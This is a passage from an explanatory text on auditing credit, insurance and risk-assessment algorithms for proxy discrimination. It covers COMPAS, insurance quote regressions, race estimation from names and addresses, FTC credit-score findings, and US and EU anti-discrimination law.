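Jackson and Mendoza called the formula in the practitioners' guide "clearly informal" and wrote that discussing "appropriate variable transformations" was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues read this as a sign that COMPAS transforms age, which would fit the bend they found in the relationship between age and the score. The published formula therefore can't be taken as the exact calculation, though Jackson and Mendoza's remarks don't quite confirm that COMPAS transforms age.

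Another objection concerned the check that the age curve had captured the whole effect of age. Rudin and colleagues had added age back as a feature and found that the boosted trees' error fell only from 0.513 to 0.507. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that age at first arrest was a feature both times and, since the two ages are related, one could have stood in for the other. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none, though they allowed that it might combine with criminal history in some complicated way.

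The most useful correction was about criminal history. COMPAS counts arrests, but Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and a single arrest can lead to several charges. They had found only a weak link between the general score and criminal history. After they grouped charges with the same date into one arrest, the scores showed a clearer lower edge against criminal involvement, and they now thought that cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on it. The counting method therefore probably explains part of the original weak link. If black defendants had longer records and the mimic measured those records badly, the estimated effect of race would also include some of the effect of their true records.

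Counting is also difficult because the court files often show a person starting probation twice with no end date in between. Rudin and colleagues had to guess who was on probation at the time of an offence, for instance by counting the 365 days after such a start as probation. The county's staff may have entered something different.

The people entering the data can also make mistakes. Rudin and colleagues list defendants with long records and very low violent scores, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who scored 1. Missing answers could explain a score that looks too high, but not easily one that looks too low if only age lowers a score. Rudin and colleagues suspect wrong or omitted inputs, but age could explain some of these cases. The list gives no ages, and their curve for the violent score is about 2.1 raw points lower at age 60 than at 20.

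Similar doubts apply to ProPublica's examples, which paired low-scoring white defendants with higher-scoring black defendants who had lighter records. ProPublica reported that one white man, who scored 1, had three drunk-driving offences and a battery on his record. Rudin and colleagues found only two drunk-driving charges in the county clerk's database, both from the same day.

### What the full questionnaire would settle

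The public records show that age has a large and probably nonlinear effect on COMPAS scores in Broward County, and that there is a racial gap in scores among people with similar recorded histories. They don't show that COMPAS uses race, and nothing in the company's formula suggests that it does. They also don't rule out proxies for race, which could be among the arrests the researchers could count or the questionnaire answers they never saw.

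Much of this would be simple to test with the 26 answers as staff entered them. COMPAS is a fixed formula, so a flexible enough mimic with every input should reproduce the raw scores almost exactly. An auditor could then add race as an input, and missing answers would not distort the result. Comparing the entered answers with court files would also show how often staff made mistakes, which cannot be worked out from the scores alone.

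Even an exact copy of the score would not explain why an item is included. To test whether difficulty in finding work acts as a proxy for race, an auditor could regress reoffending on the items and check whether that item's coefficient shifts when race is added. When Rudin and colleagues predicted rearrest with boosted trees from the features already available, adding race lowered the share of wrong predictions only from 31.2% to 30.9%. This suggests that a score fitted to those outcomes would have had little effect of race for other inputs to absorb. But the share of wrong predictions is a crude measure, and arrest records may be biased.

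Jackson and Mendoza wrote that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring, which would already allow agencies to run these tests. Defendants lack this access. In the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, the court required reports containing a COMPAS score to include a warning to judges that the company treats its weights as proprietary, but a defendant still could not learn how the formula had produced his score. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

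## Audits of insurance prices and loans

Anyone can ask an insurer for a quote, so an auditor of insurance prices can choose the driver, the car and the address and see the resulting price. The researchers who studied COMPAS did not have this option.

### A regression of prices is a small mimic model

The standard audit regresses the quoted price on a few accepted measures of risk and on group membership:

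$$\text{price} = a + b\,(\text{risk}) + \kappa\,(\text{group}) + r$$

The weight $\kappa$ is the average difference in price between the groups at the same measured risk. The residual $r$ is the part of the price that the regression does not explain. The regression is a mimic model with very few features, so a nonzero $\kappa$ has the same possible causes as a coefficient shift: direct use of group, a hidden input or a badly fitted curve.

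Huang and Hooker applied this audit to quotes that ProPublica published in 2017, from 34 Illinois insurers in 923 zip codes. Every quote was for the same driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. Within each insurer, only the zip code varied. They classed the 104 zip codes where at least half of the residents are not white as minority zip codes. Their two risk factors were the zip code's average losses per insured vehicle, as reported by the state insurance department, and whether the zip code is in Chicago.

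Quotes averaged $482 in minority zip codes and $356 elsewhere, a difference of about 35%, although losses were only 12% higher. Huang and Hooker then fitted a separate regression for each insurer, using the logarithm of the price so that $\kappa$ translates into a percentage difference. Every insurer quoted between 9% and 43% more in minority zip codes at the same measured risk.

That is the source of the paper's headline figure of $34 to $158 a year. Huang and Hooker applied every percentage to the same average quote of $370, so the dollar amounts are not the actual differences at each insurer.

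### Standard errors when prices are not random

Insurance pricing systems are usually deterministic, so two identical drivers get the same quote. The residuals of a regression fitted to these quotes are therefore approximation error, not the random noise that textbook regression assumes, and requesting a quote again would reproduce its residual. The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling, since a different set of drivers or zip codes would give a slightly different $\kappa$.

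The usual standard error assumes that the residuals are equally spread everywhere, which approximation errors have no reason to be. The simplest case, a comparison of two groups with no risk factors, shows what goes wrong. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the sizes of the groups and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the standard deviations of their residuals. In large samples, the correct variance of the estimated gap is

$$\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}$$

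The usual formula pools the two spreads, and the algebra then simplifies to

$$\frac{s_1^2}{n_2} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_1}$$

The usual formula for the standard error of the difference between two group means divides each group's variance by the size of the other group. This doesn't matter if the groups have the same size or the same variance, but Illinois has 104 minority zip codes and 819 others. Suppose an insurer's residuals have a standard deviation of $40 in the minority zip codes and $20 elsewhere. The correct standard error is $3.98, but the usual formula gives $2.41. If the standard deviations are reversed, the correct figure is $2.41 and the formula gives $3.98. An auditor can't fix this by always rounding up, because she doesn't know whether the formula's result is too high or too low until she has calculated both figures.

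With risk factors in the regression, the correction is the *sandwich estimator*:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}(\hat\beta) = (X^\top X)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i \hat r_i^2\, x_i x_i^\top\Big)(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

Here $x_i$ lists the features of file $i$, $X$ is the table of all the files, and $\hat r_i$ is the file's residual. The formula pairs each squared residual with its own file's features instead of averaging all the squared residuals together. Huang and Hooker use a version called HC3, which enlarges the residuals of files with unusual features, because such files pull the regression towards them and so have residuals that are too small. Statisticians have long used these estimators for uneven noise, and most statistical software includes them.

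In the Illinois data, the corrected standard error ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual one, and for 14 insurers the two differed by more than 15%. The correction did not change the conclusion for any insurer, because every $\kappa$ was about seven standard errors or more from zero by either method. It would matter more in an audit with smaller gaps or fewer quotes.

### How large a gap is acceptable

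A significance test checks whether the gap is exactly zero, so an insurer fails over a few cents if there are enough quotes and passes despite a large gap if there are too few. Huang and Hooker therefore use *equivalence testing*, in which the insurer passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within a tolerance fixed in advance. If the interval straddles the limit, the auditor needs more data.

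The audit required insurers to meet two tolerances taken from regulatory practice, and none of the 34 met both. The price gap had to be below 5% of the average quote, or $18.51, and the ratio of prices had to be between 0.80 and 1.25.

All 34 insurers failed on the 5% limit. On the ratio alone, the results would have been mixed, with 17 intervals entirely inside the band, 9 entirely outside it and 8 straddling its edge. For half of the insurers, the verdict therefore depends on which tolerance a regulator prefers. The paper's text says that no interval comes near the ratio's upper limit, but its table contradicts this.

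### The proxy test on the same quotes

Huang and Hooker also looked for a coefficient shift. They regressed each insurer's prices on measured risk and the Chicago indicator, added the minority indicator, and tested whether the weight on risk had changed. Write $\hat\phi$ for that weight before the addition and $\hat\phi'$ for the weight after it. The variance of the shift is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi-\hat\phi') = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi') - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi,\hat\phi')$$

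According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice is to treat the two weights as independent and drop the covariance term. But both regressions use the same quotes, so a sample that raises one weight almost always raises the other. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the weight on risk shifted by 12.5%. Including the covariance term reduces the standard error from 0.0245 to 0.0021, which puts the shift 15.7 standard errors from zero instead of 1.3. A reduction of that size implies a correlation of about 0.99 between the two weights.

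Huang and Hooker attribute the problem to deterministic prices, but any two regressions on the same data overlap in this way. Dropping the term would be a mistake even if prices were random.

The corrected formula showed a significant shift at all 34 insurers, while the usual one showed none. At 16 insurers the shift also exceeded 10%, a threshold Huang and Hooker chose by judgment. Two passages in the paper give the number of newly detected insurers as 17, but the full results table supports only the counts of 34 and 16.

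These 34 detections add less evidence beyond the price gaps than they seem to, because any insurer with a price gap must also have a shift, in the same proportion. By the formula for omitted-variable bias, the shift equals $\kappa$ times the slope from regressing the minority indicator on the risk factors. That slope is the same for all 34 insurers because they have quotes in the same 923 zip codes, and the published figures imply that it is about 0.092. For example, Metropolitan Property and Casualty has a $\kappa$ of 0.356 and a shift of 0.033, while Garrison has 0.087 and 0.008.

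For a fixed set of zip codes, the shift and $\kappa$ should therefore be the same number of standard errors from zero. They differ in the paper, where Garrison's $\kappa$ is about 9 standard errors from zero and its shift is 4, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. All 34 shifts would be significant on either calculation.

The 10% threshold also produces some odd results, because it compares the shift with the insurer's weight on risk. USAA Casualty's quotes were 9.5% higher in minority zip codes, and its shift of 11.5% exceeds the threshold. State Farm Mutual's quotes were 25% higher, but its shift of 7.4% falls below the threshold because its prices respond more strongly to measured risk.

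A shift also doesn't show that the insurers used risk as a proxy for race. They may never have used the state's loss figures. If the insurers ignore race, the shift would vanish once the regression included all of their inputs in the right form, so a shift means that the regression lacks something related to the minority share of a zip code.

On average, the regressions explained only 44% of the variation in each insurer's log prices, even with the minority indicator included. Much of the rest probably comes from the insurers' own ratings of each territory, which could reflect real differences in claims or be hard to justify.

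The insurance industry objected to ProPublica's original analysis, arguing that a statewide loss figure is a poor substitute for an insurer's own estimate of risk. The losses date from 2012 to 2014, several years before the quotes. If the figure measures risk badly, the regression will adjust too little for risk. There are signs of this at Metropolitan Property and Casualty, where a zip code with 10% higher losses had quotes only about 2.5% higher.

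But adjusting too little for losses can't easily explain the whole gap. Even after a fully proportional adjustment for the 12% difference in losses, average quotes would still be about 21% higher in minority zip codes. Risk could explain that remainder only if the state's figures understated the risk in minority zip codes specifically.

The audit covers one driver with excellent credit, so it can't show how insurers treat people with poor credit or a past accident. It also compares places, and a white driver in a minority zip code gets the same quote as a black neighbour with the same details. Several of the 34 insurers are sister companies with nearly identical prices, so the data cover fewer than 34 separate pricing systems.

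### Guessing race from names and addresses

To compare people instead of places, an auditor needs to know each customer's race, which insurers and most lenders don't record. Auditors often estimate it with a method called *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*. For each racial group $k$, let $a_k$ be the share of people with the customer's surname who belong to the group, and $h_k$ the share of the group's members who live in the customer's area. The probability that the customer belongs to group $k$ is then

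$$\frac{a_k h_k}{a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2 + \dots}$$

Suppose there are only two groups, black and white, and 40% of people with a certain surname are black. Suppose also that three in 10,000 of the state's black residents and one in 10,000 of its white residents live in a certain area. The odds that a resident of that area with that surname is black are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or two to one. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. This assumption fails when relatives live near each other.

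Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names. They ran it on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, and gave each voter the most probable label. About 74% of the voters it labelled black were black. But it correctly labelled only 65% of the black voters, and labelled most of the remaining black voters white.

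They then matched each voter to the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code, and estimated the gap in premiums between black and white voters in several ways. The estimates in the last two rows control for age, sex, and each zip code's income, poverty and unemployment.

| How the gap was estimated | Black voters' extra premium, dollars a month |
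|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 2.66 |
| Predicted effect of mixing the groups | 1.71 |
| Inferred race | 3.42 |
| Self-reported race, with controls | 1.74 |
| Inferred race, with controls | 2.27 |

The second row is calculated from the labelling errors. About 22% of the people labelled black are white, and about 11% of those labelled white are black. If mislabelled people paid the average premium of their true group, people labelled black would pay $2.08 more than the average white voter, and people labelled white would pay $0.37 more. The gap between the labelled groups would then be $1.71, so mislabelling alone would hide more than a third of the true gap.

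The estimate from inferred race was instead 29% too large, because the errors depend on where people live. The method uses addresses, so it tends to label white residents of heavily black areas as black, and black residents of heavily white areas as white. For every 1,000 black voters a zip code had beyond the statewide proportion, the method's count of black voters rose by about 224 relative to the true count. Xin and colleagues found that these errors were related to premiums, even after adjusting for each area's racial mix, income, poverty and unemployment. The estimate from inferred race therefore includes some of the effect of neighbourhood on price as if it were an effect of race.

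The controls reduced both estimates, but the one from inferred race was still 31% too large. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the estimate from inferred race was close to the true figure with the controls. An auditor without self-reported race can't tell whether her estimate is close or too large. Xin and colleagues cite earlier mortgage studies in which inferred race exaggerated disparities, and others in which it understated them.

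The data are a severe test because the premiums vary only by zip code, age and sex. Errors related to address would probably distort the result less in an audit of prices that depend mostly on driving records.

### Credit histories and car insurance

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, avoided most of this problem by getting data on race from the Social Security Administration. Congress had asked the FTC whether credit-based insurance scores act as a proxy for race. These scores summarise a person's credit history, including late payments, debts and the age of accounts, and car insurers use them to predict claims.

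The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) found that the median African American customer was at the 23rd percentile of scores and the median Hispanic customer at the 32nd, compared with the 54th for white customers. Adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income raised the African American and Hispanic medians only to the 27th and 37th percentiles.

The FTC looked for a proxy effect by building models that predicted the cost of claims, first without credit scores and then with them. It measured how much the scores raised each group's average predicted risk, then repeated the comparison with race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income added to the models.

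| Rise in predicted risk when scores are added | African Americans | Hispanics |
|---|---|---|
| Without race, ethnicity and income in the model | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| With race, ethnicity and income in the model | 8.9% | 3.5% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The FTC counted the last row as the proxy effect and called it small. The effect is about a ninth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanics. It is a coefficient shift expressed as a change in predicted risk. Because the regression predicts claims rather than the insurer's prices, it can show whether scores help predict claims independently of race. The FTC also found that lower scores went with higher claims within each minority group, which could not happen if scores predicted claims only by revealing race.

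The other 8.9% is still a substantial burden, and the FTC did not know why credit history predicts car insurance claims. Household income may explain this, but the FTC could not test it properly because it knew only the median income of each customer's neighbourhood. The small proxy effect for race does not rule out that scores act as a proxy for something else.

The FTC also tried to design a fairer score. It built one model with race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income included during training, and another using only white customers' data. These resemble the two versions of the averaging remedy described earlier. A third model gave less weight to credit variables that differed widely between groups. None of the three narrowed the differences in scores between groups while still predicting claims well. This is unsurprising for the first two, because their methods remove only the proxy effect,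 which was small.

Adding credit scores to the model lowered predicted risk by 4.9% for Asian customers and 1.6% for white customers, even though the two groups had similar scores. The FTC attributed the difference to two other features, being a new customer and having low coverage limits. Both were common among Asian customers, and the model gave them less weight once it had credit scores. The effect of a new feature on a group therefore depends partly on which existing features lose weight, and an auditor who compared only the groups' credit scores would have missed this.

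The study has known weaknesses. The trade publication insideARM reported that the data came from five insurers with 27% of the market and dated from 2000 and 2001. One of the five FTC commissioners dissented because she distrusted the data's integrity. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center accused the FTC of playing down its own findings about race. That objection is more about emphasis than the calculations, since the same table shows both a small proxy effect and a large difference between groups.

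### Loan grades and the housing crisis

Tan and colleagues trained their mimic model of Lending Club's loan grades on loans made from 2007 to 2011. These loans had all reached the end of their term, so the records showed who had defaulted. They report no results by race or sex for these loans, so we can't tell from the mimic's fit whether the grades relied on proxies for protected attributes.

In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans made in 2007 and 2008 than for later loans. This pattern was much weaker in the mimic model. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club updated its model cautiously, with some delay.

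Hindsight could also explain the difference. The outcome model learned from defaults that happened after Lending Club had graded the loans, and no lender in 2007 had those records. An auditor who compares a mimic model with an outcome model should therefore check what information was available when the audited model made its decisions. Otherwise she may mistake the effect of an unforeseeable event for a flaw in the model, or for bias if the event hit one group harder.

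### Does a flexible mortgage model work out race?

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, distinguish two reasons a more flexible model might predict default better. It might capture the true shape of each feature's effect, which they call *flexibility*, or it might infer race from combinations of features, which they call *triangulation*.

The earlier example of cars and landlines illustrates triangulation, because only the combination of the two reveals a person's group. Everyone in group B has exactly one of them, while everyone in group A has both or neither. If the lender trains a linear regression to predict its old scores from income, car and landline, the regression gives car and landline no weight, and the old 10-point gap between the groups disappears. A decision tree trained on the same features can learn to deduct 10 points from anyone with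 exactly one of the two, which restores the whole gap.

An auditor can separate the two effects by giving both models the protected attribute and comparing them again. In this example, the linear regression then fits perfectly and the tree's advantage disappears, which shows that all of it came from triangulation. In the example where scores drop suddenly at high debt, a linear regression that includes group still misses the drop, so a tree would still do better because of its flexibility.

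Fuster and colleagues compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the newer models. In a simulated credit market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between and within groups, mainly because the newer models were more flexible. If that holds for real lenders, stopping a model from inferring race would leave most of the added disparity in place. But real lenders may use different features and set prices differently.

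More recent findings conflict on whether better models help disadvantaged borrowers. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) reports that credit data predict default less well for disadvantaged groups, with an R-squared 16% to 18% lower. It attributes this mainly to thin credit files, which contain too little information for any model to use. In the terms used for mimic models, these groups have a lower best possible fit, which a better algorithm can't raise.

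*Credit Scores* (2024) compares a machine-learning model with a conventional credit score and finds that the model improved accuracy most for young, low-income and minority consumers. It handled thin credit files and past defaults better. The model could still be less accurate for these groups than for others, since a larger improvement may close only part of the gap. The result does not necessarily contradict Fuster and colleagues, who used a different baseline and also examined who would get better terms.

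*Credit Scores* found that the length of a person's credit history had a sizeable effect on the conventional score but mattered less in the model trained on actual defaults. Young people necessarily have short histories, so this feature can act as a proxy for age. A score that gives it more weight than defaults justify would penalise young people, even if nobody intended it. An auditor would still need to check how much the feature's weight changes when age is added as an input.

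Huang and Hooker summarise two newer lending studies. Hurlin and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding which variables make a credit score unfair. Hu and colleagues (2025) studied algorithms trained on people's biased decisions about small loans. Like the lender's new model, even algorithms with no fairness constraint reproduced only part of the bias. Removing the bias from the training data improved the results further.

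## How the law treats proxies and reconstructed decisions

Whether the lender may deduct 6 points from applicants who live in district D depends on where it lends and what the loan is for. In the United States, credit cards and mortgages now fall under different rules, and European rules differ from both.

### Consumer credit in the United States

Starting in 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test, effective July 21, 2026.

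Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral feature is now unlawful only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected trait. A lender therefore can't defend itself merely by showing that race wasn't an input to its model. But somebody has to prove intention, which is hard when a training algorithm set the weights. The lender's model deducts 6 points for district because the old scores penalised group B, and perhaps nobody at the lender knew this.

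Even a lender that learns of the effect and keeps the feature may not intend the effect in the legal sense. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent requires acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993) drew a similar line for proxies. An employer had fired a 62-year-old shortly before his pension vested. Vesting depended on years of service, which tend to rise with age, but the Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not in itself age discrimination. It would be age discrimination if the employer had used pension status to target older workers.

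The CFPB did not say what statistics would prove intent. An industry commenter asked it to state that a statistical imbalance alone can't establish disparate treatment, but the agency left the question to the courts. The coefficient shift in a regression of the lender's old scores would be useful evidence, though emails about why somebody kept the feature would probably be stronger evidence.

Outside mortgage lending, plaintiffs also lack data on applicants' race. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking for it, so an analyst usually has to estimate it. Some commenters wanted the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep making such estimates to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

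The CFPB's main argument for the change is the wording of the Act. The employment statute covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the housing statute covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute has no such phrase about effects. Opponents reply that the housing statute's section on property transactions has no such phrase either, yet the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under it. The CFPB answers that this section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if disparate impact claims did not exist. Opponents also cite a statement in a 1976 Senate report that courts could consider the effects of a creditor's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate impact claims.

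Fair housing groups and two companies sued in Washington in May 2026, but according to Consumer Finance Monitor they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and briefing runs until January 12, 2027. The second lawsuit, which Rouzer describes, also challenges the CFPB's narrowing of a ban on discouraging applicants. That ban had stopped lenders from choosing not to market in black communities. An audit of scores would miss this practice because people who never apply have no file.

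### Mortgages and jobs

Disparate impact claims are still available in employment and housing. The Supreme Court recognised them for employment in 1971 and for housing in 2015, and Congress wrote them into the employment statute in 1991. If the lender makes mortgages, an applicant can challenge the deduction for district D without proving that the lender intended to discriminate, and leaving race out of the model is no defence. She has to show that a particular policy caused the disparity, and the lender can then try to justify the policy.

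A mimic model can help a plaintiff identify the policy, but it can't show whether the policy uses district or house prices if the two always coincide. The employment statute allows for this difficulty by letting her challenge the whole selection process as one practice if she can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis.

Federal agencies are withdrawing from disparate impact enforcement. An April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. NCLC, the consumer law group that represents plaintiffs in the second lawsuit, describes the credit rule as part of that effort. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed deleting its disparate impact rules. Individuals can still sue under the statutes, but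 they rarely have the records needed for a statistical case, which an agency can demand.

### Insurance in Colorado and New York

An insurer can violate Colorado's 2021 insurance statute without intending to discriminate. The statute covers outside consumer data and algorithms that correlate with a protected trait and produce disproportionately bad results for people with that trait. Using them is illegal if the harm exceeds what their relationship to losses and costs can reasonably justify. A penalty for district D could therefore be legal if the district predicted claims well enough.

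In 2023 the state's insurance division circulated a draft test for life insurers. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums between groups. A statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, would lead to further tests of individual variables. Errors in estimating race could push an insurer over that limit. In the North Carolina data, using estimated race exaggerated the gap between black and white voters by about 30%, which would make a true gap of 4% look like 5.2%.

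In a July 2024 circular letter, New York's financial regulator said that insurers should check whether their data or models have a disproportionate effect on a protected group, look for a legitimate explanation, and search for a less discriminatory alternative. The letter lists several suitable statistics but sets no threshold for passing.

Huang and Hooker match the two states' tests to two criteria, the absence of proxy discrimination and equal prices after adjusting for legitimate risk factors. They note that neither state names the criterion it is testing. The choice of criterion can determine the result, as it did for the lender when income and group both predicted repayment.

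### The European Union

EU equality law covers race and sex in access to goods and services, including credit and insurance. It covers age, religion, disability and sexual orientation only in employment, although national laws may go further. *Indirect discrimination* resembles disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. Intention is irrelevant, so leaving out the protected attribute is no defence. *Direct discrimination* generally cannot be justified in this way, so it matters whether using a proxy counts as direct.

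In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company hung its meters more than 6 metres up in a mainly Roma district, but within easy reach elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. The Court also let the complainant, a shopkeeper who was not Roma, rely on the law. By the same reasoning, an applicant from group A who loses points for living in district D might have a claim.

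In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had asked a customer for extra proof of identity because he was born outside the EU. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, because a country of birth doesn't by itself establish ethnic origin and nothing showed that a particular ethnic group was worse off. Pregnancy, by contrast, is a perfect proxy for sex because only women can become pregnant. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court therefore treated refusing to hire someone because of pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, whatever the employer's motive.

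After the Court ended insurance pricing by sex in *Test-Achats* (2011), the European Commission advised that insurers could keep using factors correlated with sex if they were true risk factors in their own right. This guidance fits the regression tests fairly well, because an analyst could add sex to a regression that predicts claims and see whether the factor's coefficient shifts.

Claimants may use statistics to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the firm must then disprove it. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court held that if a pay system is completely opaque, women need only show that they earn less on average than men across a relatively large number of employees. A lender that hid its formula could face a similar argument about average scores.

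Faithfully copying earlier decisions does not excuse a discriminatory model either. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, trained a program on its past admissions decisions. The program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality later found that the school had discriminated.

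The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, hiring, and pricing of life and health insurance. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Data protection law otherwise tightly restricts the use of data on race, but the Act lets developers use it under strict conditions to detect and correct such biases. Ceccon and colleagues object that nobody has defined how developers should do this in practice.

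The Act's original text applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. For systems such as credit scoring, the delay would end by December 2027 at the latest, so a lender should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

For a model that never receives the protected attribute, the regimes compare as follows:

| Law | Is leaving the attribute out a defence? | When is proxy use disparate treatment or direct discrimination? | Statistical proof |
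|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer credit | Yes, unless someone intended a proxy | When someone chose or applied the proxy intentionally | No set test; courts decide |
| US housing and employment | Not against disparate impact | When someone chose the proxy to target a group | A disparity caused by a particular policy |
| Colorado insurance | No | The statute doesn't require intention | Disproportionate harm beyond what losses and costs justify |
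| New York insurance | No | The letter's effects test doesn't require intention | Disproportionate effect, with no fixed threshold |
| EU equality law | Not against indirect discrimination | When the reason relates to the trait, or the proxy is inseparable from it | Facts suggesting discrimination, which the firm must then disprove |

### Proposals for a legal test

Firms have to decide for themselves when a variable is too strong a proxy to use. Sharma cites interviews in which practitioners complained that regulators had given them no concrete metrics. Some institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, and lenders typically delete the features they identify as proxies.

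A law could ban features with high proxy capacity. The ban would be easy to enforce because an inspector could check the inputs before the lender had refused anybody, without repayment records or evidence of motive. But it would miss features that are weak proxies individually and strong ones together, and it would discard information about real risk. Reviewers already accept credit scores even though the scores differ clearly between groups.

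Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes comparing whole models instead. If two models predict repayment equally well, the lender should use the one with less total proxy power. A lender that loses no accuracy by switching has no business reason to keep the proxy. For models that differ slightly in accuracy, Fagan suggests lawmakers could develop caps on proxy power over time. He would make plaintiffs responsible for finding the better model, provided they can get the data, because he doubts defendants would search hard.

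Fagan's main example doesn't work as he describes it. A bank predicts default perfectly from surname changes and the number of joint accounts, but only because these reveal who is divorced. A statistician then replaces them with military service, which is supposedly unrelated to marital status and predicts default just as well. This is impossible, because if the risk of default depends only on whether someone is divorced, any feature that predicts the risk perfectly also reveals who is divorced. Fagan concedes in a footnote that military service would probably be correlated with marital status.

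The lender has the same difficulty. Dropping district raises the mean squared error in predicting repayment by 9 whether repayment depends on income and district or on income and group. In the second case, the error rises because district helps to reveal group. Fagan's comparison can't distinguish these cases, so without a cap or a better alternative, the lender could keep district in both. The comparison does rule out district when repayment depends only on income.

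*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that race cannot be separated from its proxies. It begins with Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian-born army veteran who could become a US citizen only if he counted as white. The question that went to the Supreme Court described his caste, ancestry and birthplace. If officials have used such features to decide what race people are, it makes little sense to remove the "racial" part of each feature and treat the rest as neutral. Testing outcomes doesn't avoid the problem, because the tester still has to decide how much difference between groups is acceptable. The article argues that these are political choices, which programmers now make by intuition.

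An auditor can accept this history and still measure the lender's penalty, because group B's average score is 3.6 points lower however people came to belong to the group. The article's criticism is more damaging to the averaging remedy, which is meant to remove a feature's proxy effect but can do so only relative to the recorded categories. Courts would still need a working definition of a proxy. The article reports that courts have recognised location and ancestry as proxies for race, but not certain hairstyles closely associated with it.

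### Giving a refused applicant the reasons

A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons if she asks for them, and the 2026 rule did not change this duty. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

A mimic model can match every score and still fail this standard. Suppose the lender writes its refusal letters from a mimic that deducts 6 points for falling house prices instead of for district. The letters would give a reason that the real model never used. An applicant might wait for prices to recover before applying again, and her score would be the same.

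The CFPB warned in a 2022 circular on complex algorithms that lenders who use such approximations to explain decisions after the fact must be able to validate the explanations' accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, so lenders should rely on the regulation and its commentary before any circular. A lender can at least test an explanation by altering one input to its own model and checking whether the score changes.

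An accurate letter may still not expose a proxy, because the commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter that named her place of residence could be sufficient without revealing that district had served as a proxy for group.

EU data protection law gives people subject to automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) entitles the person affected to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be.

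For a low-income applicant in district D, the lender could explain that she would have scored 48 instead of 42 at an address outside the district. The house-price mimic would wrongly predict no change if only the district differed. The AI Act separately provides a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements.

An outside auditor can also use mimic models to check the reasons a lender gives in its refusal letters. If the letters to applicants in district D list only income, but no mimic can reproduce the lender's scores without using district or something closely tied to it, the stated reasons are probably incomplete.
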